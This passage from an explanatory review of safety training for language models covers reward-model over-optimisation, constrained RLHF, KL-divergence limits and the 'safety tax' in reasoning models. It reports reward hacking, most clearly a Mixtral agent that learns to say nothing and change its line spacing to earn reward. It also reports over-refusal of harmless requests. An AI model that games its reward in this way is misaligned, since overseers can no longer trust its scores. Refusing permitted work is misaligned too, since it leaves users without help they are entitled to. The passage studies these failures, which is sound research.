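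A badly chosen constraint can lower both the proxy score and the true value. Suppose a designer forbids any mention of medicines, which rules out policies A and B and leaves only C, which sends every patient away. The score falls from 10 to 4 and the true value from 2 to 1.

The harm score is a proxy too, because it comes from a model that learned from human judgments. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a dataset of such judgments, reports that after Safe RLHF training, the language model Alpaca-7B had lower harm scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Those scores came from a learned cost model, so they are evidence that the answers became less harmful only to the extent that people would agree with that model.

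### Too much of a good score

Too much optimisation against a reward model makes a language model worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by using a "gold" reward model in place of people and treating its scores as the truth. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models to imitate the gold model, then optimised language models against the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the proxy score almost always keeps rising during optimisation, while the true score rises for a while and then often falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that using a larger language model doesn't, because the gold score peaked at a similar KL divergence whatever the language model's size.

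In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) used constraints to keep rewards from rising past the point where text quality peaks. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a real person's reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As each reward rose, an evaluation score built from other measures of text quality first rose and then fell. For each reward, they called the level where the score peaked a proxy point.

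Their best method required both rewards to reach their proxy points and stay there, while keeping the language model as close as possible to the original. It scored higher in evaluation than ordinary PPO with tuned weights on the two rewards, and stayed more stable when the researchers trained with both methods for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low or too high made the result worse. Another constrained method, which maximised the rewards without letting them pass their proxy points, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

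These constraints, which were unrelated to harm, helped because they stopped the model from earning reward that no longer matched quality. The evidence comes from one small model on one task, and the evaluation score was a substitute for human ratings. Every version of the method also needs some access to the true measure to find the proxy points. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method as a baseline for a single learned reward model, again using a gold model to find the proxy point.

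### Staying close to a trusted model

Limiting a model's KL divergence from a reference model may be a simpler way to restrict how far it can optimize the proxy. But Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this limit may not keep a capable agent safe. Designers trust the people whose writing the reference model imitates, but they can only measure how close the agent stays to the reference model.

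Suppose careful people would never follow some harmful plan, but the imitator hasn't seen enough examples to rule it out and gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always follows the plan diverges from the imitator by only $\ln 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$ nats, although its divergence from the people is infinite. In general, an agent that always does something to which the imitator gives probability $p$ has a divergence of $\ln(1/p)$ from the imitator. A budget of 10 nats for a whole conversation therefore permits any behaviour to which the imitator gives a probability of at least 1 in about 22,000, and a budget of 20 nats permits anything down to 1 in about 485 million.

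Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an ideal imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data, favouring shorter ones. When something happens for the first time, this imitator still gives some probability to people switching to a simple new behaviour. Maximising reward is often simple to describe, so an agent can wait for a new event and then earn nearly the maximum reward. Its divergence from the imitator, in bits, is roughly the combined length of short programs for the reward, the event and the reward target. More training data barely helps, because although it uses up the simplest new events, the complexity of the simplest one left grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

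They tested for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and a separate program rewarded it for positive feeling in the student's replies. The original Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference model. When the agent could diverge from the reference model by up to 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, earning a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it fell silent less reliably.

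Most of the divergence came at the start, because once the conversation had gone quiet, the reference model also gave silence a high probability. A longer conversation therefore has a lower average divergence per token even if silence is just as frequent, so a per-token limit would mislead a designer. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat agent in 85%.

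The experiment shows that a modest KL budget permits strange behaviour, but it does not show that the result could be catastrophic. Silence was easy to describe, but the experiment does not confirm that the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple, which the theory depends on. The theory is also about an imitator that no computer can run.

Cohen and his co-authors propose a more cautious imitator. It considers every explanation that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. If one of those explanations is true, this probability never exceeds the probability that the people would take that action, so an agent within a KL budget of the cautious imitator is also within that budget of the people. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. It asks less often as it learns,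 but nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator for a language model.

### Does safety training make models less capable?

Researchers often call a loss of ability after safety training an alignment tax or safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions, and that the available remedies only partly reduced the loss. Chua and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that the method in *Safe RLHF* reduced harmful output more than ordinary RLHF did, without much loss of helpfulness.

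The largest losses appear in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built from Qwen-32B-instruct, for five rounds on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They compared two sets of responses. DirectRefusal has a short, fixed line of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain has long reasoning. The table gives the percentage accuracy on two mathematics tests (AIME24 and MATH500) and a science test (GPQA), and the percentage of 1,000 harmful questions that got a harmful answer.

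| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but left the model less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. SafeChain reduced accuracy by 7 points and still left almost a third of the answers harmful.

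The loss also depends on the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA with SafeChain, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and his co-authors suspect that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so the training text was close to what this model would have written anyway. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points on GPQA with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

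### Losses that safety forces and losses that training causes

Huang and his co-authors conclude that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results show that the trade-off is common with this kind of training, but not that safety requires it. A model that responded to harmful questions as the DirectRefusal version does and to all other questions as s1.1-32B does would give harmful answers 0.8% of the time and average 63.4% on the three tests, provided that none of the test questions counts as harmful. A policy can respond differently to every request, so this one belongs to the set of safe policies. The 31-point loss therefore came from training, which changed how the model handled mathematics while teaching it to refuse.

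Suppose a model gets 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and earns 1 point for each useful answer and 0 for each refusal. The original model answers all of them and earns 100 points. A model that refuses only the harmful ones earns 90, so safety requires a loss of 10 points. Suppose the trained model also refuses 8 harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal, and has lost the ability to answer 5 others. It earns 77 points, 23 fewer than the original model, and 13 of those lost points were avoidable.

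Some losses are unavoidable because a harmful answer would also have been useful. Others arise because the model's input doesn't identify who is asking. If a student and a poisoner type the same question about a toxin, the model must treat them alike. Much also depends on which questions the designer counts as harmful. Huang and his co-authors use "what is the f word in Spanish?" as an example of a harmful question, and a rule against answering it would disappoint a language learner however well the model was trained. The SafeChain version of their model neither refused the question nor gave the right word.

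#### Reducing the avoidable loss

If training causes most of the loss, a better method should reduce it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the safety tax as

$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\{0,\ J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\},$$

where $J_r$ is the average score on harmless reasoning problems, $\theta_0$ is the model before safety training and $\theta$ is the model after it. This compares two trained models, so it measures something different from the gap between the best unrestricted policy and the best safe one.

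They trace the tax to conflicting updates. Let $g_s$ be the change to the model's parameters that most improves safety and $g_r$ the change that most improves reasoning. If the two point in partly opposite directions, their inner product $\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$ is negative, and a step towards safety makes reasoning worse. The method removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min\{0, \langle g_s, g_r\rangle\}}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r.$$

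With two parameters, suppose $g_r = (0, 1)$ and $g_s = (2, -1)$. The corrected step is $(2, 0)$, which still improves safety but no longer works against reasoning. When the conflict is large, the correction removes much of the safety step, so the method also favours reasoning problems that conflict less with safety. Sun and colleagues claim that this effectively eliminates the tax, with fewer needless refusals, in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematics shows only that each corrected step does not harm reasoning, apart from an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. These errors can add up over a long training run.

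*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an alternative that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. It also cites a finding that shorter reasoning in the safety data gives a better trade-off. DirectRefusal had short reasoning and did the most damage, but its reasoning was also identical in every example, so length may not have been the cause.

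Other methods leave all the model's parameters unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost as the language model generates text. Chen and colleagues use labelled examples to learn a safe region among the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. If the activations leave this region, the method moves them back, much as a safety filter replaces an unsafe action. Otherwise it leaves the text unchanged. In tests on three small models against nine kinds of attack, the method kept accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test while making attacks much less successful than most rival defences did. This supports the view that most of the tax comes from retraining, although multiple-choice questions are an easier test than long reasoning.

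### Capability training that keeps a model safe

Training for capability can also reduce safety, as when s1.1-32B learned to reason and became far more harmful. Cho, Song and colleagues examined whether this loss of safety depends on the training method in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when a program confirms that the answer is correct. This reward is harder to exploit than a learned reward model, but it measures only correctness.

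Across five sets of harmful prompts, the models' share of harmful answers fell by 3 percentage points on average after RLVR and rose by 25 after supervised fine-tuning.

Their theory explains why RLVR might leave safety unchanged. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning by $e^{g/\beta}$, where $g$ is its chance of success, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that 80% of a model's lines of reasoning are safe, and training makes successful lines four times as likely relative to the rest. If half of each group succeeds, the safe share stays at 80%. If half of the safe lines but all of the unsafe ones succeed, it falls to 71%.

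The averages make the comparison between the two kinds of training look more even than it is. Starting from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, RLVR raised accuracy on AIME24 from 13.3% to 16.7%, which is one extra question if the test has the usual 30. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 53.3% in one model and 60.0% in another. The supervised models became more harmful, but they also learned far more, so the results don't show which method is safer for the same gain in ability. RLVR did produce larger gains elsewhere. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 63.6% to 80.2% while harmful answers on the largest prompt set fell from 62.6% to 52.6%, but that model had little safe behavior to lose.

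Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was safer to begin with, and on the same 1,000 prompts its share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after RLVR. That share is still much lower than the 50.3% of s1.1-32B, but the rise is several times the standard error and is obscured in the average over all the RLVR models. The theory doesn't predict this rise, because it treats each request separately, so training on mathematics shouldn't change the answers to harmful questions. In a real network the same parameters produce both kinds of answer, and a change that improves one can worsen the other.
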